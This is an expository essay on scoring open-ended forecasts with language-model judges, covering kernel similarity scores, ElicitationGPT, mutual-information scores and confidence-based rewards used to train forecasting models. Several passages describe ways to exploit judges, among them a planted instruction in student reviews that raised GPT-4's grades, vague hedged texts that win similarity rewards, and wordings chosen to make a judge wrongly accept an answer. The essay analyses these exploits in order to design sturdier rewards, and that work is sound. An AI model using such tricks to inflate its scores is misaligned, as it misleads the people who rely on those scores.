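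The closest test on recent models uses images. In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the similarity of pairs of images from 1 to 9. Swapping the order of the two images changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.87 points on average, depending on the model, or roughly 0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

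An asymmetry of that size would distort a forecast slightly. Suppose the judge gives "raise" 0.45 when the bank holds rates, but gives "hold" only 0.35 when the bank raises them. A forecaster who believes the chances are 40% raise, 35% cut and 25% hold would then do best to report about 42%, 36% and 22%. She gains only about 0.001 by misreporting, but a buyer who believed her numbers would underestimate the chance of a hold by three percentage points.

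Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested for positive definiteness. They arranged the ratings in tables of 32 images, used one rating for both orders of each pair, and set each image's similarity to itself at 1. A symmetric table is positive definite if all its *eigenvalues*, which measure how much it stretches or flips space in particular directions, are positive. All five judges for which they report this had some negative eigenvalues, which made up between 0.7% (Kimi-K3) and 6.4% (Gemma 4 12B) of the total size of the eigenvalues.

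A negative eigenvalue doesn't always make the kernel score improper, because the condition only has to hold on differences between forecasts. In the central bank example, a vague text rated between about 0.742 and 0.775 gives the table a negative eigenvalue, yet honesty remains optimal. Two or more negative eigenvalues always break the condition, but Ghiasvand and colleagues report only the total size of the negative eigenvalues, not how many there are.

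Even a small negative share can still reward misreporting. When the vague text scores 0.8, the central bank table has one negative eigenvalue, which makes up only 2.3% of the total. The forecaster still gains 0.049 by abandoning her honest report, because she can choose the one misreport that exploits the flaw. Several of the image judges had larger negative shares. Judges of text could do better or worse, and vague texts are a particular risk because they can seem fairly close to everything.

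Text ratings should at least pass a simpler check. The similarity of two texts should never exceed the average of each text's similarity to itself. Direct rating prompts usually pass, but the fact-listing formula that Aksoy and colleagues tried would often fail, because it gave identical passages such low scores. So a formula can look more objective than a rating but be less suitable for a kernel score.

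### Repairing the ratings

The buyer can easily fix the asymmetry by asking for each rating in both orders and using the average, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

Ghiasvand and colleagues set the negative eigenvalues to zero, rebuild the table and rescale it so that every item again has a similarity of 1 to itself. In the central bank table with the vague text at 0.8, this lowers the vague text's similarity to about 0.74 for a raise or a cut and 0.75 for a hold, and changes the other entries by about 0.01 or less. The honest report then again has a higher expected score than the vague text, 0.557 compared with 0.491. The adjustment also seems to lose little of the information in the judge's ratings. In six comparisons, image models trained on adjusted tables agreed with the judge's original ratings about as well as models trained on unadjusted ones.

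The repair, however, assumes a fixed table. If the buyer builds the table from the forecaster's own samples and then repairs it, her report changes the similarity scores, and the proof that honesty is optimal no longer applies. The buyer would need to rate every pair of permitted texts before the forecaster reports, which for 1,000 texts means 499,500 pairs. Ghiasvand and colleagues reduced the work for 1,000 images by rating pairs only within small groups, but still needed 44,450 ratings, at an estimated cost of $28 to $63 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could use separate small tables because they wanted training data for another model, whereas a scoring rule needs one consistent table for all the texts a forecaster might submit.

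Another possible fix is a bonus for exact matches, which raises each text's similarity to itself and leaves the other ratings unchanged. This in effect adds a small Brier score to the kernel score. With the vague text at 0.8, raising each text's similarity to itself from 1 to 1.05 is enough to make honesty optimal again. But the bonus has to grow with the number of ways to say the same thing. If every text had a hundred equivalent wordings, the bonus would have to be a hundred times as large, and the score would mostly reward guessing the exact words.

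For open-ended text, the most practical repair is probably to train an embedding model to imitate the judge. Ghiasvand and colleagues did this with images. They used the repaired tables to adjust CLIP, an older model that turns images and texts into embeddings, and then compared new images without calling the judge. On pairs of images not used in training, the rank correlation between the adjusted model and its judge was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.17 to 0.29 before training. The same approach with texts would give the buyer a similarity measure that is positive definite for any sentence a forecaster might write.

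With that guarantee, the buyer would get a cruder measure of similarity. In Ajith and colleagues' study, BERTScore, which also compares numerical representations, agreed less well with human annotators than the language model judge did. An embedding that barely changes when "not" is added would place a forecast and its opposite close together. The forecaster would have no reason to lie about which of the two she expected, but she would also have almost no reason to work out which was right, because both would earn nearly the same score.

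## Can a language model read the forecaster's beliefs out of the text and score those?

A kernel score still depends on how similar texts seem. A buyer can avoid this by having a language model infer the forecaster's beliefs from the text, then scoring those beliefs with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

### Turning a text into a list of answers

Wu and Hartline built a system of this kind, ElicitationGPT, to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. The reference text is the instructor's review of the same homework. A language model first reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then finds the share of these reviews that agree with each point, which is the point's base rate. Finally, it classifies the student's review as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on each point.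 The system treats silence as a report of the base rate and scores the student's answers against the instructor's with a proper scoring rule.

For central bank forecasts, the bank's past announcements could take the place of the instructor's reviews. Suppose the bank raised rates in 20% of them, cut rates in 20% and held in 60%. One point on the list is then "the bank raises rates", with a base rate of 0.2. The buyer scores it with the Brier form, 1 minus the squared error. If a forecaster knows only the base rate and says nothing about a raise, the rule treats her as having said 20%, and she expects

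0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.84.

A blind "no" has an expected score of 0.80 and a blind "yes" 0.20, so she does best by staying silent.

Wu and Hartline's own experiments use a different rule for each point. It comes from *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, where Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to find out more when scores are limited to a fixed range. For a single quantity, the best rule is *V-shaped*: an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when her belief equals the base rate and rises in a straight line on either side. With a base rate of 0.2, a correct "yes" scores 1, a correct "no" 0.625, silence 0.5, a wrong "yes" 0.375 and a wrong "no" 0.

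| Forecaster and report | Expected Brier score | Expected V-shaped score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate, stays silent | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Knows only the base rate, says "no" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Knows only the base rate, says "yes" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Finds out the truth and reports it | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Finding out the truth adds 0.20 under the V-shaped rule and 0.16 under the Brier form. But the V-shaped rule is not strictly proper, since a blind guess earns as much as silence. Li, Hartline and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of any strictly proper rule breaks such ties. (The formula printed in Wu and Hartline's paper appears to swap the payments for the two wrong answers. Taken literally, it would give a blind "no" 0.575 and so reward guessing.)

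### What the theorems cover

Wu and Hartline prove two results. The first is that honest reporting is optimal if the language model reads every text perfectly and the forecaster, on each point, either knows the truth or has only the base rate. This follows from the scoring rule being proper, because the model's answers are exactly the forecaster's beliefs.

The second result allows the model to misread texts in any way, but covers only a forecaster who has no information beyond the base rates. Whatever she writes, her expected score can't exceed the base-rate score. The model turns her text into some fixed list of answers, and the outcome is a draw from the base rates. Under a proper rule, no fixed list has a higher expected score than the base rates.

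This protects the buyer from some manipulation. When Wu and Hartline planted an instruction in students' reviews telling the grader to score slightly higher, GPT-4's direct ratings rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same instruction might change the answers that ElicitationGPT extracts, but it couldn't raise an uninformed reviewer's score above the base-rate score. The proof requires the model to read the report without seeing the outcome text, because otherwise the planted text could make the answers depend on the outcome.

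Neither result covers forecasters who are partly informed, as most are. Even if the model reads her text perfectly, such a forecaster can only answer "yes", "no" or nothing on each point. On a point with a base rate of 0.2, the Brier form makes "no" her best answer if her belief is below 10%, "yes" if it is above 60%, and silence in between. The forecaster from the central bank example believes 40% raise, 35% cut and 25% hold, so she should say nothing about a raise or a cut. For a hold, which has a base rate of 0.6, she expects a score of 0.75 from "no" and 0.69 from silence. Her best report is therefore "the bank will not hold rates", even though she believes there is a 25% chance that it will.

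The V-shaped rule makes this worse. A forecaster's best answer is "yes" whenever her belief is above the base rate and "no" whenever it is below, so if the base rate is 20% and her belief moves from there to 21%, she should answer "yes".

Misreading is a separate problem. Wu and Hartline say it is "unclear" whether their system stays proper when the model gets some answers wrong. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger theorem, that the system is proper for forecasters who know a point or have only the base rate, provided the model misreads each point less than half the time. That would be enough if "yes" and "no" were the only readings, but the model can also read a text as silent on a point. Suppose the model reads "yes" correctly 55% of the time and as "no" otherwise, and reads silence correctly 55% of the time and as "yes" otherwise. Under the Brier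 form with a base rate of 0.2, a forecaster who knows that the bank will raise rates expects a score of 0.55 from saying so and 0.65 from staying silent.

A good model would make far fewer mistakes. If both error rates were 5%, the forecaster would expect 0.95 from saying "yes" and 0.39 from staying silent. So accurate reading protects honesty in clear cases, but the proof needs a stricter condition than the model reading correctly more than half the time.

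### Fitting a proper rule to human grades

The first tests of ElicitationGPT used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on three small classes, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, to keep students from earning credit for easy remarks about clarity. Its ranking of students correlated with the instructor's grades for their reviews at 0.63 to 0.65. GPT-4's direct ratings correlated more strongly in two classes (0.84 and 0.73) and less strongly in the third (0.43). When GPT-3.5 read the reviews, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two classes tested.

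A proper rule can still give grades that no instructor would give. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore search among proper rules for the one closest to a set of existing grades. For each point, a rule consists of six scores, one for each combination of the student's answer (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth. They choose the scores that minimise the average squared difference from the instructor's grades, subject to two conditions. A true answer must score at least as high as any other, and a student who knows only the base rate must expect to score at least as high by staying silent as by guessing. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best set of scores.

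On a scale from 0 to 10, the fitted rule's average squared gap from the instructor's grades was 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same grade and 9.54 for unfitted ElicitationGPT with averaged V-shaped scores. The fitted rule's correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted one. These correlations are across single reviews, which are noisier than the student averages in the earlier tests. A plain judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated with the instructor at 0.55 on the same material. The program could also fit a proper rule to the judge's ratings, with a correlation of 0.71.

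These results come from about 24 reviews per assignment. The system lists ten to twelve points for each assignment, so there are 60 to 72 payments to choose. The conditions limit these choices but still leave a lot of freedom for so few reviews. A correlation measured on the same reviews used to set the payments would overstate how well the rule grades new ones.

A proper rule can't copy an instructor who rewards lucky guesses or confident padding. This limit accounts for part of the remaining gap of 1.73, and the rest comes from noise in the grades and whatever the list of points leaves out. Fitting the six payments without the two conditions would show how much of the gap is due to properness.

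The conditions also allow rules that give almost no incentive. Giving everyone the same score is proper, and the fitted rule comes close to this on points that hardly affected the instructor's grades, such as whether a submission was well structured. A buyer who fits a rule to graders' judgments of forecasts would get weak incentives on any point the graders gave little attention.

### Scoring how well the report predicts the outcome text

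Another approach needs no list of points. A language model assigns probabilities to texts, so the buyer can ask how much more likely the outcome text becomes once the model has read the report. Write q(y) for the probability the model gives to outcome text y without the report, and q(y | r) for the probability after reading report r. The *mutual-information score* is

S(r, y) = log q(y | r) − log q(y).

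The forecaster can't affect the second term, because it doesn't depend on r. The first term is a log score for the forecast the model infers from her text, so her expected score is highest when q(y | r) matches her belief. Honesty is therefore optimal if the model infers the right belief from the honest text.

The next table applies this to the central bank example, using natural logarithms. Without a report, the reading model assigns the base rates of 20% to a raise, 20% to a cut and 60% to a hold. The readings in the second column are invented.

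| Report | What the model reads: raise, cut, hold | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "40% raise, 35% cut, 25% hold" (honest) | 40%, 35%, 25% | **0.25** |
| "The bank will probably raise rates" | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.16 |
| "The bank will adjust policy to the data" | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0 |
| "The bank will raise rates" | 90%, 5%, 5% | −0.50 |

The vague text, which scored highest when rewards were based on similarity, now scores zero because it gives the model no information. The forecaster expects the flat prediction to score below zero because they think it is probably wrong.

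Misreading does less harm here than a judge's errors do under a similarity score. The forecaster's expected log score is highest when the model's reading matches her belief. Any other reading lowers it by the *KL divergence* between the two, a measure of how far apart they are. So if the model's reading of the honest text is within ε of her belief on this measure, she can gain at most ε by writing anything else. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result. The reading has to be accurate only for honest texts. A strange or manipulative text may produce a strange reading, but that reading is still a set of probabilities and is scored like any other.

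This guarantee depends on the probabilities adding up to 1 over all possible outcome texts. A language model's probabilities for successive words have this property, but many commercial services don't reveal them. A common substitute is to ask the model how strongly the report supports the outcome text and convert its answer into a ratio. Xu and colleagues use seven levels, from one-eighth as likely to eight times as likely. But the model could rate a raise, a cut and a hold as each eight times as likely given the same report. A forecaster who found a text with that effect would earn log 8 whatever happened.

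*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) introduced the score with the subtracted term as the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). GEM multiplies the model's probabilities for each successive token, or piece of a word, in the reference text. Lu, Xu and colleagues' version, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), omits the subtraction, which changes the size of the score but not which report is best.

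GPPM is designed for reviews that nobody can check, so it scores each review against another reviewer's text. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that it is approximately a reviewer's best choice if the other reviewer works hard and tells the truth. A forecaster scored against a description of what happened does not have to rely on anyone else's honesty, but her report must not influence that description. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) makes this an explicit condition for a proper score on written advice. A widely read forecast might violate it by moving markets before the bank's meeting, and so might an outcome text written by someone who had read the forecast.

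Lu, Xu and colleagues also propose giving the reading model a synopsis, such as the abstract of the paper under review, along with the report. A review that only repeats the abstract then adds nothing to the prediction. For forecasts, the synopsis could be the question and its public background. The forecaster would then earn nothing for stating the current interest rate, because the background would already include it.

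### Asking whether two texts belong together

A buyer without access to token probabilities can use a simpler score. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a language model whether two texts describe the same source. They ask this about the report paired with its own reference text, and about the report paired with an unrelated reference. The score is 1 if the model answers yes only for the first pair, 0 if it gives the same answer for both, and −1 if it answers yes only for the second. The average over many tasks estimates *total-variation mutual information*, so the score is called TVD-MI.

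The unrelated reference removes credit for generic content. "The bank will adjust policy to the data" fits the right announcement, but it also fits any other central bank announcement, so the model's two answers cancel. This works only if the unrelated reference is the same kind of document as the right one, because the vague text would get full credit if it were compared with a football report.

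The theoretical support for these scores is the *data-processing inequality*. If a forecaster rewrites her report without learning anything more about the outcome, the mutual information between report and outcome can't rise. Hedging, exaggeration and padding therefore can't raise a perfectly measured score on average.

A forecaster can preserve all the information in her reports and still be dishonest. Suppose she always writes "cut" when she expects a raise, and "raise" when she expects a cut. A buyer who knew the code could reverse it, so she would lose nothing under exact mutual information. She loses only because the reading model interprets her words in their ordinary sense. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge another limit: a strategy that adds "shared but unhelpful overlap" goes beyond rewriting, so the inequality doesn't rule it out. An example would be adding details of the current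 rate that appear in this announcement and not in others.

TVD-MI also rewards the wrong summary of a forecaster's belief. Let T(r, y) be 1 if the model says that report r fits outcome text y, and 0 if not. With b(y) as the frequency of each outcome among the unrelated references, her expected score is

Σ [p(y) − b(y)] × T(r, y), summed over the possible outcomes.

She gains from fitting each outcome that she considers more likely than usual, and loses from fitting the others. With the base rates above, a raise contributes 0.20, a cut 0.15 and a hold −0.35. Her best report is "the bank will change rates", which earns 0.35, compared with 0.20 for "the bank will raise rates". The buyer learns which outcomes she considers more likely than usual, but not how likely she thinks they are.

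Xu and colleagues' new score creates a similar incentive. It splits the reference into statements, and a model checks whether the report supports each one. The score is the share of statements the report supports in the right reference minus the share it supports in unrelated ones. Suppose a governor resigns in 1% of announcements, and the forecaster thinks the chance this time is 5%. If each text contains the same number of statements, she can raise her expected score by writing that the governor will resign. She thinks this is very probably false, but it is more likely to match this announcement than another. An honest "there is a 5% chance that the governor will resign" earns no more, even if the model counts it as support.

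Xu and colleagues distinguish their metrics from proper scoring rules for probabilities. GEM can be both kinds of score if its reading model is accurate. The yes-or-no scores measure shared information, which is useful for comparing reviews but doesn't make a forecaster state her probabilities.

### How these scores did on the tests

Xu and colleagues put three mutual-information scores through the same degradation and manipulation tests as the plain judges.

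| Score | Degradations missed, out of 37 | Rewrites that gained, out of 30 | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Statement-level score | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Four plain judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

The statement-level score did best on both kinds of manipulation. Its three misses all involved the texts written from thin context. Some judges rewarded those texts significantly, but the statement-level score didn't. Five of GEM's seven failures were on reviews of machine-learning papers. Rephrasing had a small effect there, 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

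No rewrite gained under TVD-MI, but the same would be true of a score that never changed, which would also miss all 37 degradations. TVD-MI missed 15 of them, which suggests that it resists rewriting partly because one yes-or-no answer about a whole text rarely changes. The statement-level score makes the same kind of comparison with many small answers and is much more sensitive to missing content.

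Robertson and Koyejo instead tested whether TVD-MI could tell pairs of faithful texts from pairs in which one text was problematic. They measured the chance that a faithful pair scores higher than a problematic one, which is 0.50 for guessing. After adversarial changes to the texts, this chance was 0.70 to 0.77 for TVD-MI and 0.54 to 0.67 for judges.

The mutual-information scores usually agreed less with human ratings than the judges did. On summaries, for example, the statement-level score had a correlation of 0.21 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for the best judge. Part of this difference may come from qualities that people value but information measures don't capture, such as clear writing. The choice of formula also matters a great deal, so a buyer can't assume that every mutual-information score works. Xu and colleagues tried twelve combinations of formula and reading method, and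 two of them correlated negatively with the ratings on at least three of the four datasets.

### From reviews to forecasts

In all these tests, the writer read a homework submission, an article or a question with a known answer. A forecaster writes about an event that hasn't happened, which raises the problem of who decides what her text should cover.

ElicitationGPT takes its points from many reference texts on the same assignment. A central bank's past announcements could supply points and base rates in the same way, but a question about a scientific breakthrough has no such record. The list of points has to be fixed before the outcome is known, or at least has to include points that turn out false. If the buyer took the points from the outcome text, they would all be true, and a forecaster who had confidently predicted a raise, a cut and a hold would be scored only on the one that came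 true and would earn full marks. A model could draft the list from the question and the background, but it would miss the outcomes nobody had thought of, which were the reason for asking an open-ended question.

Outcome texts also leave things out, and the buyer needs a rule for each kind of omission. When an instructor's review doesn't mention a point, ElicitationGPT assumes that the work was satisfactory. If an announcement doesn't mention the governor's resignation, there almost certainly wasn't one, but we learn little about whether a vote was unanimous from the fact that the vote isn't mentioned.

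GEM avoids the list because a language model gives some probability to every possible outcome text. But the forecaster's score then depends on every word of that text. A forecaster can raise the probability the model gives to the announcement by revealing its likely length and phrasing, without saying anything about interest rates. Lu, Xu and colleagues reduce this effect by having a model first summarise the texts in a standard style. Forecasts would also need to be summarised this way, in a style fixed in advance.

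Band, Li and colleagues (2024) chose the points differently in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They took a question and answer from an existing dataset and asked a model to write a paragraph on the broader topic. A reader, simulated during training, used the paragraph to give probabilities for the possible answers to the original question, and the log score of those probabilities was the writer's reward. Because the questions came from the dataset, the writer couldn't choose points it would score well on. After Llama 2 7B was trained this way, readers drew better-calibrated probabilities from its text than from the text of models trained for factual accuracy, at a similar level of accuracy. This was not forecasting, because the answers were already known when the model wrote, but resolved forecasting questions could replace the dataset's questions.

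Their method also converts "probably" into a number, which ElicitationGPT does not do. Lu, Wu and colleagues give "the base case is likely correct" as an example of a 70% belief, but they prompt the model reading the text to count partial support for one side as support for that side, and to avoid answering "neither" whenever possible. As a result, "likely correct" and "certainly correct" would usually get the same reading and the same score. This did little harm in the reviews they studied, which rarely expressed doubt, but it matters more in forecasts, where the doubt is much of what the buyer is paying for.

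A model that converts words into probabilities may choose the wrong ones. If it converts "probably" to 90%, a forecaster who believes 70% earns more by using a weaker word that the model converts to 70%. Her score is then based on her true belief, but a person may read the same sentence as 55%.

The model's own estimate of the event may also affect its output. Suppose its estimate for a raise is 30%, and after reading a forecast it outputs the midpoint between 30% and the stated probability. A forecaster who believes 60% should then write 90%, because that makes the model output 60%. A mutual-information score needs the output to reflect only what the forecaster believes, which may be hard to get from a model with extensive knowledge of central banks.

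## Does asking for a probability alongside the answer solve the problem?

A buyer doesn't need a model to convert "probably" into a number if the forecaster writes the number herself. In the design now used to train open-ended forecasters, she gives a short answer and a confidence u, which is her stated probability that the answer is right. A judge then gives a match verdict c, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward is

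c − (u − c)².

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second applies the Brier penalty to the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0% confidence, both score 0.

### Why honesty pays

Let q be the forecaster's belief that her answer will match. Her expected reward is

q − [q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u²] = q² − (u − q)².

The last term is zero only when u equals q, so whatever answer she gives, she does best only by stating her honest confidence. Her expected reward is then q², which is largest for the answer most likely to match. In the central bank example, she should say "raise, 40%", for an expected reward of 0.16. The expected reward would be about 0.12 for "cut, 35%" and 0.06 for "hold, 25%".

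*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem and shows how far it extends. Both terms are necessary. If the buyer used only the Brier penalty, "raise, 40%" would have an expected reward of −0.24, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the forecaster would do best by being wrong on purpose. This incentive exists because, when the stated confidence u is low, a right answer incurs a larger penalty than a wrong one. A payment for right answers removes the incentive if it is at least as large as the biggest possible difference between the two penalties. For the Brier penalty that difference is 1 − 2u, which never exceeds 1, so a payment of 1 is just enough. For the log score the difference has no upper limit, so no fixed payment is enough. With a payment of 1 and a log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer would beat any real answer with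 less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A simpler reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models to admit ignorance on factual questions. Under this reward, a forecaster should answer if her belief is above one half and otherwise say "I don't know", as our forecaster would. The buyer therefore learns only which side of one half her belief is on.

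In practice, the confidence term improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often lack evidence. A program checked the answers by exact string match, so no language model judge affected the results. The group measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, across ten bands of confidence. When the reward was correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the confidence term reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with similar accuracy.

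The comparison slightly overstates the new reward's benefit, because the first model's confidence had never affected its reward. But prompting that model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so the improvement came mostly from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to six datasets from outside the training domain, where calibration error averaged 0.21, down from 0.46 with training on correctness alone but still large.

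### Putting the similarity score back in

The proof requires c to be 0 or 1. A designer who wanted to give credit for near misses might replace it with the similarity score s. If A is the average similarity that the forecaster expects for her text, her expected reward becomes

A − (variance of s) − (u − A)².

Her best confidence is now A, and she earns the average similarity minus its variance. The next table compares the two versions, assuming a judge that gives verdicts never accepts the vague text.

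| Answer | Match verdict: best confidence | Match verdict: expected reward | Similarity score: best confidence | Similarity score: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will raise rates" | 40% | **0.16** | 57% | 0.44 |
| "The bank will cut rates" | 35% | 0.12 | 53% | 0.40 |
| "The bank will hold rates" | 25% | 0.06 | 55% | 0.48 |
| "The bank will adjust policy to the data" | 0% | 0 | 60% | **0.60** |

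Under a similarity reward, asking for a confidence alongside the answer makes hedging more attractive. The vague text scores 0.6 whatever happens, so it loses nothing to variance, while "raise" scores from 0.2 to 1 depending on the outcome and loses 0.13. This widens the vague text's lead over "raise" from 0.03 under similarity alone to 0.16. "Hold" overtakes "raise" for the same reason. If the probabilities of a cut and a hold stay in their original ratio, the forecaster must now be 62% sure of a raise before she commits to it, up from 44%.

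The forecaster still reports its confidence honestly, but that confidence is now a prediction of the judge's similarity score, not the probability of an event. For example, "The bank will adjust policy to the data, 60%" correctly predicts a similarity score of 0.6. A buyer who checked the forecaster's calibration against the judge's scores would find it perfect.

A lenient verdict causes a similar problem. If the buyer counts any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match, the vague text matches every decision, so the forecaster can submit it with 100% confidence and earn the full reward of 1. It is harder to object to less extreme leniency, such as a judge accepting "The bank will change rates" for both a raise and a cut. That answer has a 75% chance of being true and would earn 0.56, more than three times as much as "raise".

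Because the reward is q², an answer that is twice as likely to match earns four times as much. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the broadest research forecasts matched about twice as often as the narrowest. With honest confidences, the broadest would earn about 0.16 each and the narrowest about 0.04. The reward therefore favors broad answers, so something else must set how specific an answer has to be.

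### How OpenForecaster keeps answers specific

Chandak and colleagues control how detailed the answers are by choosing suitable questions. Their question-writing model must choose answers that appear word for word in a news article, are not numbers and are the only correct reply. A second model rejects questions that could have several correct answers or that the article does not settle. Of about 745,000 draft questions, 40% passed this check, and 52,183 remained after further filtering. Each question also states the form of the answer. The question about Ukraine's next prime minister asks for the full name as given in parliament's announcement, so "an experienced minister" would not match.

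The reward and the judge place some limits on the forecaster. The judge's instructions require strict matching but allow for differences in capitalization and common aliases. The forecaster loses a point if a program cannot extract an answer and a probability from its reply. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the judge in training and Llama-4-Scout in testing, so a model that had only learned to fool the first judge would gain less in the test. They also manually checked the judges on answers to 207 validation questions.

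The resulting model, OpenForecaster 8B, was trained with a slightly different reward, because with c − (u − c)² the model replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. In theory any real guess with honest confidence is better than that, but an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025. The expected reward turns negative if the model states more than twice the true chance, in this case more than 10%, so a slightly overconfident model does better by not guessing. Chandak and colleagues increased the reward for being right, changing the formula to 2c − (u − c)². The increase doesn't depend on the stated confidence u, so honest confidence is still best, but the 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525, which stays positive up to a stated confidence of about 28%. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy rose with no loss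 in the confidence score.

The extra reward also weakens the incentive to be broad. The expected reward becomes q + q², so the broad research ideas in the earlier comparison would earn 2.3 times as much as the narrow ones instead of four times.

In one of the smaller training runs, on 20,000 open-ended questions, accuracy on the validation set rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the average of c − (u − c)² rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model would have scored slightly better by stating 0% every time, which gives a score of 0. A model that was right 22.4% of the time and always stated 22.4% would have scored 0.050, so the trained model must have been able to tell its better guesses from its worse ones.

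The prompt explains the scoring formula, and the model sometimes refers to it. Partway through training, while predicting which Australian state a storm would hit, it wrote "I need to be honest about my confidence" and settled on 60%. On a question about which country would face a new 25% US tariff, it never gave the right answer, India, but its confidence fell from 85% at the start to 60% and then 30% in later versions. The paper selected these examples, but they fit the average improvement.

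### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a strict judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The reward depends on the verdict, so the forecaster's best confidence is the chance that the judge will accept her answer. For "raise" this is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.44.

She should therefore say 44% when she believes 40%. With these error rates, her best report is too high for any belief below 67% and too low for any belief above it. The distortion is worst for unlikely answers: she should say 14% when she believes 5%. She still picks the most likely answer, as long as the error rates are the same for every answer.

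A buyer who knows the rates can reverse the calculation and convert 44% back to 40%. Alternatively, the buyer can correct the reward, so that the honest number is the best one to report. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for scoring forecasts against an unreliable record of what happened. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. Let S₁ be the reward the forecaster should get if she is right, and S₀ the reward if she is wrong. The buyer pays

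- [(1 − a) × S₁ − b × S₀] / (1 − a − b) if the judge accepts the answer
- [(1 − b) × S₀ − a × S₁] / (1 − a − b) if the judge rejects it.

For "raise, 40%", S₁ is 0.64 and S₀ is −0.16, so the payment is about 0.69 if the judge accepts the answer and −0.25 if it rejects it. The judge accepts a right answer 95% of the time, which makes the average payment for a right answer exactly 0.64. The average for a wrong answer is exactly −0.16. The judge's mistakes cancel out on average, so the forecaster again reports 40%.

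The correction makes the reward noisier. The gap between the two possible rewards grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.18 here but would be 2.5 if both error rates were 30%. If the rates add up to 100%, the verdict carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

Estimating how often a judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones is harder than applying the formula. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project on forecasting whether scientific findings replicate, calls this "the remaining challenge". The judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine these two rates. If a judge is right 95% of the time and a third of the answers it sees are correct, it could be accepting 7.5% of wrong answers, rejecting 15% of right ones, or making some mixture of both errors. A buyer would have to label accepted and rejected answers by hand and estimate each rate separately.

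Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without labels, by comparing three independent reports on each of many questions. How often a single report is yes, how often two are both yes, and how often all three are yes give three equations. These determine both error rates and the share of questions whose true answer is yes, provided the buyer knows whether that share is above one half. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a later version whose estimates approach the true rates as the numbers of questions and forecasters grow, under certain assumptions. A buyer could try this with three language models as judges. But the method assumes that the reports err independently once the truth is given, and similar models are likely to accept the same wrong answers. The method would then count shared errors as correct answers. For the same reason, the 97% agreement between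 Chandak and colleagues' two judges is limited evidence that they are accurate.

No correction of this kind works if the forecaster can influence the error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts "cut" 20% of the time, perhaps because announcements often mention past cuts, but wrongly accepts "raise" 10% of the time. "Cut" then has a 46% chance of acceptance and "raise" 44%, so the forecaster should predict a cut even though she thinks a raise is more likely. She might also find a wording of "raise" that the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the time. Under the corrected reward, which assumes 10%, her best confidence becomes 54% and her expected reward rises from 0.16 to 0.29. The correction slightly increases the gain from this trick, because it widens the gap between the rewards for acceptance and rejection. Requiring short answers in a fixed format, such as a person's full name, protects against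 this better than the formula does, because it leaves little choice of wording.

### Does the stated number match what is inside the model?

The theorem identifies which confidence earns the highest reward, but it doesn't show whether training produces that confidence. To investigate this, Sarfati and colleagues examined the internals of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a different model trained by reinforcement learning on Chandak and colleagues' questions. They do not give the exact reward used in training, so their study tests a trained forecaster, not the formula above.

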